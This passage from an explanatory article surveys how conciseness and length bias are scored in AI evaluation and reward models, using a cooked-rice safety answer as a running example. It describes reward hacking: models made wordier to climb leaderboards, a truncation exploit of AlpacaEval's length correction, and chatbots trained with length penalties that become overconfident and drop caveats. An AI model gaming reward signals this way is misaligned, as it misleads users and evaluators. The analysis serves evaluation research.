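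Two additions would show whether raters fail to notice an omission or do not mind it. Some raters could score each answer alone. If omission neglect is at work, the complete answer's advantage should shrink, because nothing would remind these raters of the missing point. Others could first read a list of the necessary points, much as Sanbonmatsu and colleagues' students saw a full list of car features. If the incomplete answer lost marks only among raters with the list, the others had probably not noticed the omission. If it lost no marks even among raters with the list, they had probably decided they could do without the point.

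## How conciseness is defined and scored

To reward conciseness, developers first have to score it. They can ask people to rate it, prompt an LLM judge or apply a formula. Most of these scores measure only how much of an answer could be cut without harm. The short rice answer has almost nothing to cut, so it can score as well as the concise one or better. A few scores also account for missing points, and their designers have to decide how many extra words a missing point is worth.

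### Scales for human raters

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) presents more than 40,000 pairs of AI answers that raters compared for the chipmaker Nvidia. Under its guidelines, raters also score each answer from 1 to 5 on five qualities, including verbosity. An answer gets a 1 if it is as brief as possible and adds nothing the question did not ask for, even if it is wrong. It gets a 5 if it is very long for the question, whether from repetition or from "rich and insightful detail".

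The verbosity scale measures length relative to what the question calls for. A thorough explanation and a rambling one can both get a 5, and neither end of the scale is better. Raters record padding separately, under clarity, where they can tick boxes for repetition and irrelevant information. They record omissions under correctness, where one box reads "Key information is missing". Raters should normally ignore the verbosity score when choosing between two answers, because the clarity and correctness scores already cover padding and omissions.

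Ties are the exception, because raters could not declare one and the guidelines required them to "slightly prefer the shorter one" if they considered two answers equal. That is reasonable when the answers really are equal, but a rater who has never heard of the fridge limit might consider the short rice answer and the concise one equal, and the rule then favours the incomplete answer. Raters could search the web to check claims, but searching is more likely to reveal a false statement than an omission.

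Wang and colleagues' method of combining ratings gives this rule more influence. Raters scored each pair from −3 to 3, with no zero. The researchers averaged the three ratings that agreed most closely, rounded the result, and excluded pairs that rounded to zero from reward-model training. If three raters break a tie at random, they will most likely split two to one, which rounds to zero. If all three follow the rule, the pair enters the training data as a slight preference for the shorter answer.

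The guidelines also told raters to skip requests for medical, legal or financial advice, so they never applied the rule to some of the questions where an unnoticed omission could do the most harm.

Brassard, Heinzerling and colleagues (2024) asked about padding more directly in *ACORN*. They gathered 3,500 short explanations for answers to multiple-choice questions about everyday situations, and five crowd workers judged each one on eight criteria. One criterion was whether the explanation contained any unnecessary statements (yes or no), and another was how much new information it added (from none to ample). The first would separate the padded rice answer from the other two, and the second should separate the short one. But a yes-or-no question doesn't measure how much padding there is, so one unnecessary phrase counts as much as a page of them.

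Brassard and colleagues then gave four LLMs the same task and compared their judgments with those of the majority of human raters, using a rank correlation where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The highest correlation was 0.93, for whether an explanation made clear how the possible answers differed. For unnecessary information, the best model reached 0.54, the lowest top score for any criterion.

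The models date from 2024, and newer ones may do better. People may also disagree about what is unnecessary. When GPT-4o replaced one of the five human raters, agreement on this criterion fell only slightly, and when Mixtral did, it did not fall at all. The models therefore agreed with individual raters about as much as the raters agreed with each other. The low correlation with the majority may be partly due to narrow majorities among the raters.

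### Instructions for LLM judges

An LLM judge can work from a longer definition of conciseness than most crowd workers would read. *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* (Sprejer, Avalos et al., 2025) uses one judge to score conciseness from 0.0 to 4.0. Answers full of repetition and filler score below 1, and an answer that is comprehensive and free of redundancy scores 4.0. The judge's instructions classify a response that is too brief to help as incomplete rather than concise.

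Few other scoring schemes draw this distinction so plainly, but the scale does not assign it a score. Every band below 3.0 describes a degree of wordiness, so the short rice answer does not fit there, and it is too incomplete for the upper bands. The judge has to choose a score without guidance from the scale. Scoring the answer also requires knowing that the fridge limit is missing, knowledge that instructions about conciseness cannot provide.

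Sprejer and colleagues combined ten such judges, each scoring a different quality, to predict which answers simulated people would like. An LLM played the 14 people, including a chief executive who prefers brevity. The conciseness judge was among those that contributed most to the prediction, and the judge for depth of explanation was among those that contributed least. Because the preferences were simulated, these results don't show what real people value.

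Arize's *Conciseness* describes a ready-made judge that developers can use to monitor their AI applications. The judge labels each answer concise (1.0) or verbose (0.0). An answer can score 0.0 for pleasantries, hedging, repetition, remarks about the model's own abilities or unrequested explanations. According to Arize, the score covers only whether the answer uses more words than necessary, and developers should use a separate evaluator for factual accuracy. The short rice answer is true, so it could pass both.

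Counting hedges as filler can also penalise caveats the reader needs. In the sentence "It's worth noting that the restaurant may already have reheated your rice once," the first four words are padding, but the rest is a safety point for anyone with takeaway rice. A judge should object only to the padding, but it might treat the whole sentence as a hedge or as an explanation nobody asked for.

Arize aims the test at excessive hedging and recommends adapting the instructions to each use, so a careful judge might distinguish useful caveats from useless ones. The judge also writes a short explanation of each verdict, which a developer can check. But whenever the judge confused the two kinds of caveat, a developer who trained a model on the score alone would be rewarding it for dropping useful ones too.

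### Compression, density and excess length

Instead of relying on a judge's overall impression, Ghafari and colleagues measure how far an LLM can compress an answer. For their metric, ConCISE, the LLM writes three shorter versions: a summary in new words, a selection of the most relevant original sentences, and a copy without the non-essential words. If the answer has A words and the three versions have S₁, S₂ and S₃, the score is the average share of words that remains:

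ConCISE = (S₁/A + S₂/A + S₃/A) / 3.

A score near 1 means there was little to cut. The paper prints a more complicated formula and defines its terms as the number of words removed. Read literally, that formula would give padded answers the highest scores, which contradicts the paper's results, so the researchers must have meant the share of words kept.

If the LLM cut the padded rice answer to about the length of the concise one each time, the padded answer would score about 0.3. The concise answer and the short one would both score far higher. Another LLM step checks whether each compressed version keeps the original answer's meaning and details such as dates and places, although the formula does not use the result. Because this step never compares the original answer with the question, it cannot detect that the original left out the fridge limit. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* raises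 a similar objection, that ConCISE uses the answer as its standard instead of what the task requires.

To test the metric, Ghafari and colleagues took answers to questions from 50 Wikipedia pages and had GPT-4o write a wordier version of each, with filler and repetition but no new facts. Three people rated the answers for conciseness and picked the more concise answer in each pair. The table shows how well each method matched their judgments. The range for ConCISE covers results from the four LLMs the researchers used to run it.

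| Method | Correlation with people's ratings | Agreement with people's choices |
|---|---|---|
| ConCISE | 0.47 to 0.63 | 90% to 94% |
| Asking an LLM directly | −0.11 | 39% |

Choosing at random would have matched people's choices about half the time, so the LLM's 39% agreement is surprisingly poor. The test was easy, which makes ConCISE's success less impressive. If each pair consisted of an answer and its padded version, as the design suggests, picking the answer with fewer words might have done just as well, but the paper reports no such comparison. The test also included no deliberately incomplete answers, so it could not show whether the metric wrongly scores incomplete answers as concise.

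Jahan and colleagues used a conciseness score that takes less compute because it needs no LLM. It relies on lexical density, the share of words that are content words. They define conciseness as being informative without redundancy, but lexical density cannot detect redundancy. Repeating every sentence of an answer once would double its length and leave its density unchanged.

By a hand count, content words make up about 30% of the short rice answer, 37% of the concise one and 44% of the padded one. The exact figures depend on how words such as "more" are classified, but the padded answer is the densest. Phrases like "a great question", "important things" and "simple tips" are full of nouns and adjectives but add no information, while plain instructions need many small words. So the weight of 0.17 that conciseness received in Jahan and colleagues' analysis of people's choices may mean that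 readers care little about dense wording, even if they strongly dislike padding.

*Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* introduces a benchmark called YapBench, which avoids this problem by fixing the standard in advance. For each of 304 prompts, the researchers wrote the shortest answer that was still correct, clear and sufficient. If a model's answer has L characters and the minimal answer has B, then

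excess length = max(0, L − B).

For "Who wrote *1984*?", the minimal answer is "George Orwell", which is 13 characters long. A reply that adds the publication date and a sentence about the plot might be 150 characters longer, and those extra characters are its excess. Of the prompts, 126 ask for a single fact like this one, 118 ask for one line of code, and 60 are empty or too vague to answer. For those 60, the best reply is a brief request for clarification. A model's overall score is the average of its median excess in each of the three groups.

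Even on such simple prompts, models with similar overall scores can be wordy on different kinds of prompts. GPT-5.2 scored 87 and GPT-4.1 mini scored 76, but GPT-5.2 ran over by a median of 190 characters on vague prompts and 21 on code, while GPT-4.1 mini ran over by 30 on vague prompts and 155 on code.

The formula does not penalise answers that are too short or wrong. "Aldous Huxley" has 13 characters, the same as "George Orwell", so it would score a perfect zero as an answer to who wrote *1984*. The researchers considered an accuracy check unnecessary because nearly any current model can answer these prompts. That is reasonable for testing existing models, but training a model on this score would reward blank replies. The researchers plan to add tasks where detail is useful so that the benchmark does not reward extreme brevity.

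If the concise rice answer is taken as the minimum, the padded one is 445 characters too long, and the short one scores zero, the same as the concise one. The benchmark contains no question like this. Prompts were removed or rewritten when people kept disagreeing about the minimal answer, and British and New Zealand advice differs on how long to keep rice. Measuring excess length works best when almost everyone agrees on what the answer needs.

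### Parsimony as a virtue of explanations

Some researchers use the word "parsimony" in its sense from the philosophy of science, where, other things being equal, the explanation that assumes less is better. *Inference to the Best Explanation in Large Language Models* (Dalal, Valentino and colleagues, 2024) builds this idea into IBE-Eval, a method for choosing between competing explanations. IBE-Eval counts the reasoning steps that connect a cause to its effect, and the concepts (in practice, nouns) that an explanation introduces beyond those in the question. An explanation with fewer steps and fewer new concepts is more parsimonious. The method weighs parsimony alongside consistency, coherence and the amount of hedging.

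These counts penalise assumptions rather than words, which suits the task because a story about why a balloon popped is usually less likely if it needs an extra person and an extra accident. In advice, however, added concepts can be useful. The concise rice answer mentions an hour, a fridge and a day, none of which is in the question, to make safety points that the short answer lacks. A score that treated these as surplus concepts would favour the short answer.

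### Scoring needed points and length together

A score can reward brevity without rewarding omissions if it accounts for both length and missing facts. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology developed such a score for TREC, its competition for search and question-answering programs. A good answer to a question such as "Who is Christopher Reeve?" needs several facts, and programs differ in which ones they include.

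*Evaluating Answers to Definition Questions* (Voorhees, 2003) describes a trial of the method with eight programs and 25 questions. For each question, an assessor listed the separate facts that might belong in an answer and marked those that a good answer must include. The assessor then noted which facts each program had found. Recall, R, is the share of the necessary facts that the answer includes. Recall alone would give a perfect score to a program that returned every document it had.

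The obvious counterweight would be the share of an answer's facts that belong in it, but assessors found it unworkable to count all the facts in an answer. One program's reply about Reeve mentioned that he "stars on Sunday in ABC's remake of" *Rear Window*, which could be one fact or four. Voorhees therefore used length as what the paper calls a crude approximation. An answer earns an allowance of 100 characters, not counting spaces, for each listed fact it contains, including optional ones. If it contains n of them and has L characters, its precision is

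P = 1 if L is at most 100n, and P = 100n / L otherwise.

The final score combines the two:

F = (b² + 1)PR / (b²P + R).

Here b sets how much more recall matters than precision. The 2004 competition used b = 3 (Voorhees, 2004, *Overview of the TREC 2004 Question Answering Track*). The table shows the formula's scores for the rice answers at b = 3 and, for comparison, b = 1, with all four safety points treated as necessary.

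| Answer | Characters without spaces | R | P | Score with b = 3 | Score with b = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 38 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.27 | 0.40 |
| Concise | 136 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Padded | 496 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.98 | 0.89 |

Unlike the measures of wasted words, this one ranks the concise answer first and the short one last. Padding barely lowers the score when b = 3, but lowers it by about a tenth when b = 1. The short answer also loses less for its omissions when b = 1.

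The exchange rate between brevity and completeness follows from the formula. Suppose that one answer includes every point but is too long, and another stays within its allowance but includes only a share R of the points. For a question with four necessary points, the two score the same when the complete answer has

L = 400 × (1 + b²(1 − R) / R)

characters. The next table converts these lengths into words, using the average word length in the padded rice answer.

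| b | Length at which a complete answer ties with one that omits one point | Length at which it ties with the short answer, which omits three |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 130 words | about 390 words |
| 3 | about 390 words | about 2,700 words |
| 5 | about 900 words | about 7,400 words |

With b = 1, leaving out the fridge limit is as bad as taking 130 words to give all four points, so a complete answer slightly longer than the padded one would score below an incomplete answer. With b = 3, the complete answer could run to nearly 400 words before it scored lower. Because b is squared, tripling it lets the answer exceed the allowance by nine times as many words before this happens.

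No calculation can show which rate is right. Someone checking whether last night's rice is safe would gladly read 130 words to avoid food poisoning, but someone asking for a definition in passing might not want to read that much. Voorhees used b = 5 in the trial and called the value arbitrary, though it reflected the greater weight assessors gave to content when judging answers as a whole.

The choice of b affected which programs ranked highest. In their overall judgements, assessors favoured two programs whose answers averaged 936 and 1,121 characters, and ranked last the two with the shortest answers, which averaged 34 and 85 characters. The formula's ranking matched these judgements when b was 5. With smaller values, a program that averaged 165 characters rose from fourth place to first, and the program with the longest answers fell from sixth to last. Eight programs are too few to settle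 what people want.

### Where the joint score fails

An allowance of 100 characters per point leaves good writers room for padding. The concise rice answer uses 136 of its 400 characters, so its author could add 264 characters of pleasantries and still get a perfect score. A tighter allowance would penalise this padding, but also answers that need a full sentence to explain a point clearly.

Small penalties for padding can also be hard to distinguish from noise in the scores. According to Voorhees, two programs' average scores on the 50 definition questions in the 2003 competition had to differ by 0.1 for 95% confidence that the difference was real. With b = 3, the padded rice answer scores only 0.02 less than the concise one. A program that padded every answer this much would probably look no worse than one that never did. Some of the noise came from the assessors, who occasionally gave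 identical answers different scores.

The list of necessary points is a more serious weakness, because omissions from it distort the score. Suppose an assessor lists only the need to heat the rice until it is steaming hot. Every answer then has full recall but an allowance of only 100 characters, and with b = 3 the scores become 1.00 for the short answer, 0.97 for the concise one and 0.72 for the padded one. The concise answer would be penalised for including its safety points. If the assessor had listed the other three points as optional rather than omitting them, the short and concise answers would tie.

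TREC's assessors were not specialists in the subjects they judged. They stood in for an average newspaper reader, and those who knew nothing about a subject began with a web search. But they drew up each list after doing their own research and reading every program's answer, so if even one program had mentioned the fridge limit, the assessor would have seen it. A similar reminder made students in the study by Sanbonmatsu and colleagues less impressed by a car with missing information. Reading all the answers makes an oversight less likely, but the assessor still has to recognise that a point is necessary, and that is where an expert would help most.

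### Counting facts instead of characters

Modern LLMs can do much of the counting that defeated the assessors in 2003. In *Long-form factuality in large language models*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2024) have an LLM split an answer into individual facts and check each relevant one with a web search. Their score, F1@K, resembles the TREC score with b = 1, but both parts have new meanings. If an answer contains S facts that the search supports and N that it does not, then

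P = S / (S + N), R = min(S / K, 1) and F1@K = 2PR / (P + R).

K is the assumed number of facts a reader wants. Unsupported claims lower an answer's precision, but length alone does not. Recall rises with each supported fact until the answer contains K of them.

If each safety point counts as one fact and K is 4, the short rice answer scores 0.40, the same as under the TREC formula with b = 1. The concise and padded answers both score 1.00. The padding doesn't lower the score because "I hope this helps!" contains no claim about rice that a search could check. With K at 64, a value that Wei and colleagues use, the short answer scores 0.03 and the other two score 0.12. A writer could then raise the score by adding true facts about spores, rice varieties and fridge temperatures, whether or not the reader needed them.

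K has some of the same influence as b, because it determines how far a longer answer can outscore a shorter one. But K only sets how many facts an answer needs for full recall, without specifying which ones. Four true statements about the chemistry of starch would earn as much recall as the four safety points, provided the LLM judged them relevant. F1@K was designed to test whether models invent things when they write at length, and it suits that purpose. To measure completeness, it would need a list of necessary points like TREC's.

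### Developers' written rules

Developers also state in plain language how long they want answers to be. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Model Spec the company's formal framework for model behavior. The first version, from 2024, included the default "Be thorough but efficient, while respecting length limits", as quoted by thezvi in *On OpenAI's Model Spec*. The constitution Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 lists needless caveats among the familiar faults of an over-cautious model.

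Most people would agree with both rules, because "efficient" and "needless" leave the hard decision open. A rater can't tell from either rule whether a reader with leftover rice needs to hear about the fridge, and "thorough but efficient" doesn't specify a value of b. When raters or LLM judges apply such a rule to two real answers, they have to decide for themselves how much completeness to trade for brevity, usually without writing it down.

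## Correcting votes and reward models for length

Developers can estimate how much length influenced the preferences of people or LLM judges, and subtract that effect. This lets them avoid scoring brevity and weighing missing points against extra words. They make this correction for leaderboards and for the reward models used to train chatbots. It makes sense if length is only a distraction, but it causes problems if longer answers win because they contain more of what the asker needs.

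### Win rates at equal length

AlpacaEval is an automated test in which a model responds to 805 instructions of the kind people give chatbots. An LLM judge, GPT-4 Turbo, compares each response with one from a fixed baseline model, and the tested model's score is its win rate. The designers at first made no correction for length, because human raters in their data had biases similar to the judge's. But once AlpacaEval became a public leaderboard, developers could climb it by making their models wordier. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) therefore estimates what each win rate would be if both models' answers were equally long.

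They fitted this formula to the judge's preferences:

P(model beats baseline) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d = (θ_m − θ_b) + φ tanh(ΔL / σ) + (ψ_m − ψ_b)γ_x.

The first term is the difference in general strength between the model m and the baseline b. In the second term, ΔL is the length of the model's answer minus that of the baseline's, σ is the standard deviation of this difference, and φ is the weight of length for this model. Because tanh levels off, a very long answer gains little more than a long one. The third term allows for the difficulty γ_x of instruction x, which may affect the two models differently. To remove the effect of length, Dubois and colleagues set the second term to zero and recalculated the win rate.

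For example, suppose a model is slightly weaker than the baseline (θ_m − θ_b = −0.3), φ is 0.8, and the model's answer is longer by one standard deviation. Since tanh(1) is 0.76, length adds 0.61 to d. If we ignore the third term, d is 0.31 and the model has a 58% chance of winning. Without the length term, d is −0.3 and the chance falls to 43%.

Dubois and colleagues also asked six models to answer in as much detail as possible, or as concisely as possible while still giving all the necessary information. The baseline model's win rate was 64.3% when asked for detail and 22.9% when asked to be concise. After the length correction, the figures were 51.6% and 41.9%. The remaining gap is an unfair penalty for brevity if the concise answers contained everything necessary, but they may have left out something useful.

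The correction moved many models up or down the leaderboard. The baseline's answers averaged 2,049 characters.

| Model | Average length (characters) | Win rate before | Win rate after | Change in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 1,140 | 15.8% | 30.2% | up 20 |
| Claude 2 | 1,069 | 17.2% | 28.2% | up 9 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 1,388 | 29.0% | 40.4% | up 5 |
| Snorkel-Mistral | 2,616 | 34.9% | 30.0% | down 8 |

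It also brought the ranking closer to Arena's, raising the rank correlation across 38 models from 0.94 to 0.98, although the improvement narrowly missed statistical significance. Arena's ranking at the time still reflected its voters' own preferences about length. The match probably improved because GPT-4, as Wu and Aji found, favours long answers much more than people do. If so, removing only part of GPT-4's preference might bring the two rankings even closer.

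A developer could exploit the correction by cutting a model's answers to a few characters, except where the full answer beats the baseline's and is about as long. The model then loses whenever its answers are short, and the regression attributes those losses to length. When Dubois and colleagues tried this with GPT-4's answers, the correction raised the win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%. Limiting the size of φ reduced the corrected rate to 12.2%. A milder version of the problem can arise without cheating if a model's answers are short because they often omit necessary points. The regression may then attribute to length some of the losses caused by the omissions.

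### Style control on Arena

Arena's voters are people, but its organisers apply a similar correction, called style control. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), a post by the research group that started Arena, introduced it. The method adds four features of the answers to the Bradley–Terry formula: their length and their numbers of headers, lists and bold passages. If z_k is the difference between the two answers on feature k, and γ_k is the weight of that feature, then

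P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d = a − b + Σ γ_k z_k.

The scores a and b then estimate each model's strength apart from these features. For length, z starts from the relative difference,

(L_A − L_B) / (L_A + L_B),

because 20 extra tokens (words or pieces of words) matter more in a short answer. The relative difference between answers of 40 and 20 tokens is 0.33, while between 520 and 500 it is only 0.02. LMSYS then put all four features on a common scale.

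Length had the largest weight, at 0.249, followed by lists at 0.031. If z is measured in standard deviations, as is usual, an answer one standard deviation longer than an equally good one has a 56% chance of beating it, an advantage of about 43 Elo points.

| Model | Rank before | Corrected for length | Corrected for length and formatting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 18 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 |
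| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (April 2024) | 11 | 8 | 9 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 10 |

Correcting for formatting sometimes changed a model's rank more than correcting for length did, even though formatting had smaller weights. Claude 3 Opus rose two places when LMSYS corrected for length alone and eight when it corrected for formatting alone. A model's change in rank depends both on how much its length or formatting differs from other models' and on how much voters reward that difference.

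Arena still used style control in 2026. In *Text style control is out of sync*, andreferretti pointed out that Gemini 3.5 Flash was missing from the downloadable style-controlled ranking, and a member of Arena's staff added it. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, however, the search leaderboard went back to the ordinary Bradley–Terry model by default in August 2025 because style had different effects there.

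In May 2026, Arena began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into comparisons, and found two new biases. Voters favoured the answer on the left, and models had an advantage if they came from the same company as the model used earlier in the conversation. Arena added a term to its formula to correct for each bias. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes another leaderboard based on users' choices, which corrects for length, formatting and loading time.

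### The experimental Llama 4 Maverick

In spring 2025, Arena ranked an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, not the version Meta released to the public. In a statement that Willison quotes, Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Arena added the public version to the leaderboard and updated its policies.

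The published analysis of the case does not show how much of the experimental Maverick's original rank came from length, because it removed the effects of length, formatting, tone and emoji together. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, posted when Arena was called LMArena, extended style control to tone and emoji. With all these features controlled, the experimental Maverick and Grok-3 dropped in the ranking, while Claude 3.7 rose. The weight of answer length was 0.238, about eight times that of headers, but this is an average over votes on many models. Arena also cautions that answers with a positive tone may simply be better.

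### When the extra words contain information

Hu and colleagues argue that length affects preferences mainly because longer answers contain more information. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, divide the quality of an answer z to an instruction x into two parts:

Q(z | x) ∝ D(z | x) + H(z | x).

D is desirability, which covers qualities such as correctness, consistency and the absence of toxic language, and does not depend on length. H is information mass, which depends on length. Hu and colleagues measure it by conditional entropy, roughly how unpredictable the text is given the instruction. Pasting the same answer three times triples its length but adds no information, because the second and third copies are predictable.

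To test the idea, Hu and colleagues had GPT-4 judge altered versions of its own answers against the normal ones, so a 50% win rate means no preference. The triple copies won less than half the time, and so did answers full of broad, unrelated detail, although their information mass was similar to that of the normal answers. When the researchers varied the amount of information instead, GPT-4 preferred detailed answers to normal ones and normal ones to concise ones. In these tests, GPT-4 rewarded information but not extra text, much as the lay raters in the earlier experiments seemed to do.

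The formula is an assumption that the experiments support only loosely. Asking for detail could also change whether the answer is correct. Entropy, like a count of facts, does not measure usefulness.

Still, the distinction shows what a length correction can remove by mistake. Going from the 10-word rice answer to the 40-word one adds three safety points, and going from 40 words to 120 adds only padding. Arena's formula for relative length, applied to words, gives

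(40 − 10) / (40 + 10) = 0.6 and (120 − 40) / (120 + 40) = 0.5.

Style control would therefore deduct slightly more for the safety points than for the padding. Suppose that 70% of voters prefer a complete answer to a shorter one, entirely because of its content. If style control applies the typical deduction of 0.249 for length, the complete answer's corrected win rate falls to about 65%. The correction could also be unfair to padded answers. If voters already dislike padding, a padded answer loses votes for it, and style control then deducts for an advantage the answer never had.

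LMSYS acknowledged that length may correlate with quality, for example when a model explains its reasoning step by step, and said it hoped to run randomised trials. The correlation could be strong, since the weight of length in the PRISM data fell by two-thirds when participants compared answers from a single model.

As an alternative to regression, Hu and colleagues propose AdapAlpaca, which compares each answer with a reference answer of similar length. They used it to test three sizes of a model before and after training on preferences. The training raised win rates on both AdapAlpaca and the original AlpacaEval, but by more on AlpacaEval, so length had exaggerated the improvement. Matching lengths avoids the need to estimate a weight for length. However, it can only show which of two similarly long answers is better, so developers cannot use it to learn whether 10 words or 40 would serve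 users better.

### How a slight preference grows in training

A small preference for length among raters can have a much larger effect on a trained chatbot. When both answers in a WebGPT pair came from models, the contractors chose the longer one 57% of the time. A reward model that learned nothing else from these pairs would give the longer answer a score

ln(0.57 / 0.43) = 0.28

points higher. This reproduces the raters' 57% exactly when the reward model predicts how people will vote. But if a developer uses the same scores to pick the better answer, the longer one wins every time.

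Training a chatbot on the scores can have nearly the same effect. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, give the standard formula for a fully trained chatbot:

probability after training ∝ probability before training × e^(score / β).

Here β is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting point. If the chatbot started out equally likely to give the long and the short answer, and β is 0.1, a lead of 0.28 makes the long answer about 16 times as likely as the short one, so the chatbot would write it 94% of the time.

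Singhal, Goyal and colleagues drew attention to the link between length and reward in 2023. *Beyond Excess and Deficiency* (Bu, Huo and colleagues, 2025) gives an example using the WebGPT data. Its uncorrected reward model tended to score longer answers higher, with a correlation of 0.51 between score and length. Judging by the model's accuracy figures, it scored the longer answer higher in nearly three-quarters of pairs, while raters preferred the longer answer in fewer than two-thirds. After a chatbot was trained on the model's scores, its average answer grew from 198 to 261 tokens.

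### Corrections that remove too much

Bu and colleagues tested two existing remedies. One balances the training data so that longer and shorter answers win equally often for any given difference in length. The other, Odin, splits the reward model's output into a quality score and a length score, and discards the length score when training the chatbot.

Both remedies treat every question alike. Bu and colleagues proposed an adaptive method that keeps both scores and uses the question to decide how much length should count:

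reward = quality score + w(question) × length score.

The table shows how often each reward model disagreed with the raters, and how long a chatbot's answers were after training with it.

| Reward model | Accuracy overall | Errors where raters chose the longer answer | Errors where raters chose the shorter answer | Average answer after training (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 62.2% | 19% | 64% | 261 |
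| Balanced data | 59.1% | 44% | 37% | 125 |
| Odin | 57.9% | 45% | 39% | 206 |
| Adaptive | 63.2% | 30% | 47% | 228 |

The two existing remedies more than doubled the errors on pairs where raters had chosen the longer answer. Bu and colleagues call these pairs "length-sensitive", but they sorted them by the raters' choices and did not check whether the questions needed long answers. Some increase was unavoidable, because the uncorrected model did well on these pairs partly by picking the longer answer so often. A reward model that ignored length and was right 60% of the time would be wrong about 40% of the time in both columns.

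The drop of three or four points in overall accuracy is better evidence that the correction does harm, but accuracy here means agreement with the raters. If they sometimes chose an answer only because it looked thorough, a reward model that no longer reproduced those choices would lose accuracy while measuring quality better.

In a second test, GPT-4o compared the trained chatbots' answers with those of the chatbot trained on uncorrected rewards. The balanced-data version won 25% of comparisons and lost 45%, Odin's won 28% and lost 31%, and the adaptive version won 37% and lost 28%. If GPT-4o favors longer answers, it may have underrated the balanced version's 125-token answers. But the adaptive version won more often than it lost even though its answers were shorter than those of the uncorrected chatbot, so length alone cannot explain that result.

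The adaptive method did less well when Bu and colleagues built the reward models on two other language models. It was more accurate than the existing remedies but slightly less accurate than no correction (63.3% against 64.5%, and 62.9% against 63.3%). The method also has to estimate from the question alone how much length should matter. For example, "Is it safe to reheat cooked rice?" looks like a yes-or-no question, and its wording gives no sign that a safe answer has four parts.

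Correcting for length can improve a reward model's accuracy. In *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2025), Huang, Qiu and colleagues estimated the average reward for answers of similar length and subtracted it from each answer's reward. This improved 33 reward models by an average of 3.11 points on RewardBench, a standard test. A correction probably helps more on tests where length had less influence on which answers were preferred.

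### Reward models that penalise wordy answers

Some recent reward models seem to have the opposite bias. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They had a language model attempt each problem 100 times, then picked one correct and one incorrect solution. They also had it rewrite the correct solution to be at least two or three times as long, with the same answer. The correct solutions averaged 171 words, the incorrect ones 184 and the lengthened ones 477.

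Each reward model then scored the incorrect solution and one of the two correct ones. The table shows how often it scored the correct solution higher. The last column shows how often it did so after a correction that Fein and colleagues devised.

| Reward model | Original correct solution | Wordy correct solution | Wordy correct solution, after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
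| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 69.8% |

DeBERTa, the oldest of the five reward models, has the familiar bias toward longer answers. It did not distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones of similar length, but it usually ranked the correct one higher when it was much longer. The other four were less accurate when the correct solution was wordy. AllenAI-Llama-8B's accuracy fell from 81.2% to 56.2%, not far above chance.

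Fein and colleagues attribute this to the newer models' training data, which developers had curated to remove the preference for wordiness. That is plausible, but they did not compare versions of the same model trained with and without curated data. The small language model that wrote the wordy solutions may also have introduced mistakes or made the solutions harder to follow.

To correct the bias, Fein and colleagues changed how the reward model represents an answer internally. Before giving a score, it turns the answer into a long list of numbers, h, which one can picture as a point in space. The researchers averaged these points for wordy solutions and for the shorter correct ones, and took the direction from one average to the other. If p is that direction, scaled to have length 1, the corrected point is

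h − (p · h)p.

If p pointed east on a map, this would erase how far east each answer lies and keep how far north. The method can therefore reduce a bias for or against length. It removed most of DeBERTa's advantage for wordy solutions and restored much of the accuracy that three of the four newer models had lost. The fourth, Skywork-Llama-8B, gained only about two points. The four newer models' accuracy on the original solutions hardly changed.

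The bias against wordiness may be specific to comparisons like these. On RewardBench 2, a broader test, all four newer models tended to give longer answers higher scores, with correlations between 0.27 and 0.47, though this may be because the longer answers there were better. For AllenAI-Llama-8B, the correction increased the correlation from 0.37 to 0.44, so a developer who looked only at this figure would think the correction had made a length bias worse.

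The practical benefits were also modest. Correcting the reward models raised average accuracy from 62.1% to 62.8% when they picked the best of 64 solutions to each GSM8K problem, but lowered it from 70.1% to 69.3% on RewardBench 2.

### Removing one bias can strengthen another

A correction that successfully shortens answers may still change the chatbot in other ways. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small Llama model with Skywork-Llama-8B as the reward model, subtracting a penalty for every token:

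new reward = original reward − λ × (number of tokens / 100).

The experiment used values of 0, 4 and 8 for λ, with four training runs each. The penalty shortened answers as intended, but the chatbot also expressed more confidence and became less accurate on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions. Its accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, did not change. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels, so ordinary training did not cause the changes.

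Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. If a chatbot can no longer raise its reward by writing more, training may push it towards some other feature that the reward model favours. Fein and colleagues had already found that this reward model favours answers that don't express doubt. Its accuracy fell by an average of 27 percentage points when the correct answer began with an expression of doubt. Phrases like "I'm not entirely sure" also add tokens, so the length penalty gives the chatbot a further incentive to drop them.

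The value of λ also determines how much reward a more complete answer loses for its extra length. The concise rice answer has 30 more words than the short one, or perhaps 40 more tokens. With λ at 4, those tokens lower the reward by 1.6 points, so training would favour leaving out the three safety points unless the reward model added more than that for including them. A reward model trained on the judgements of raters who had never heard of the fridge limit might well add less.

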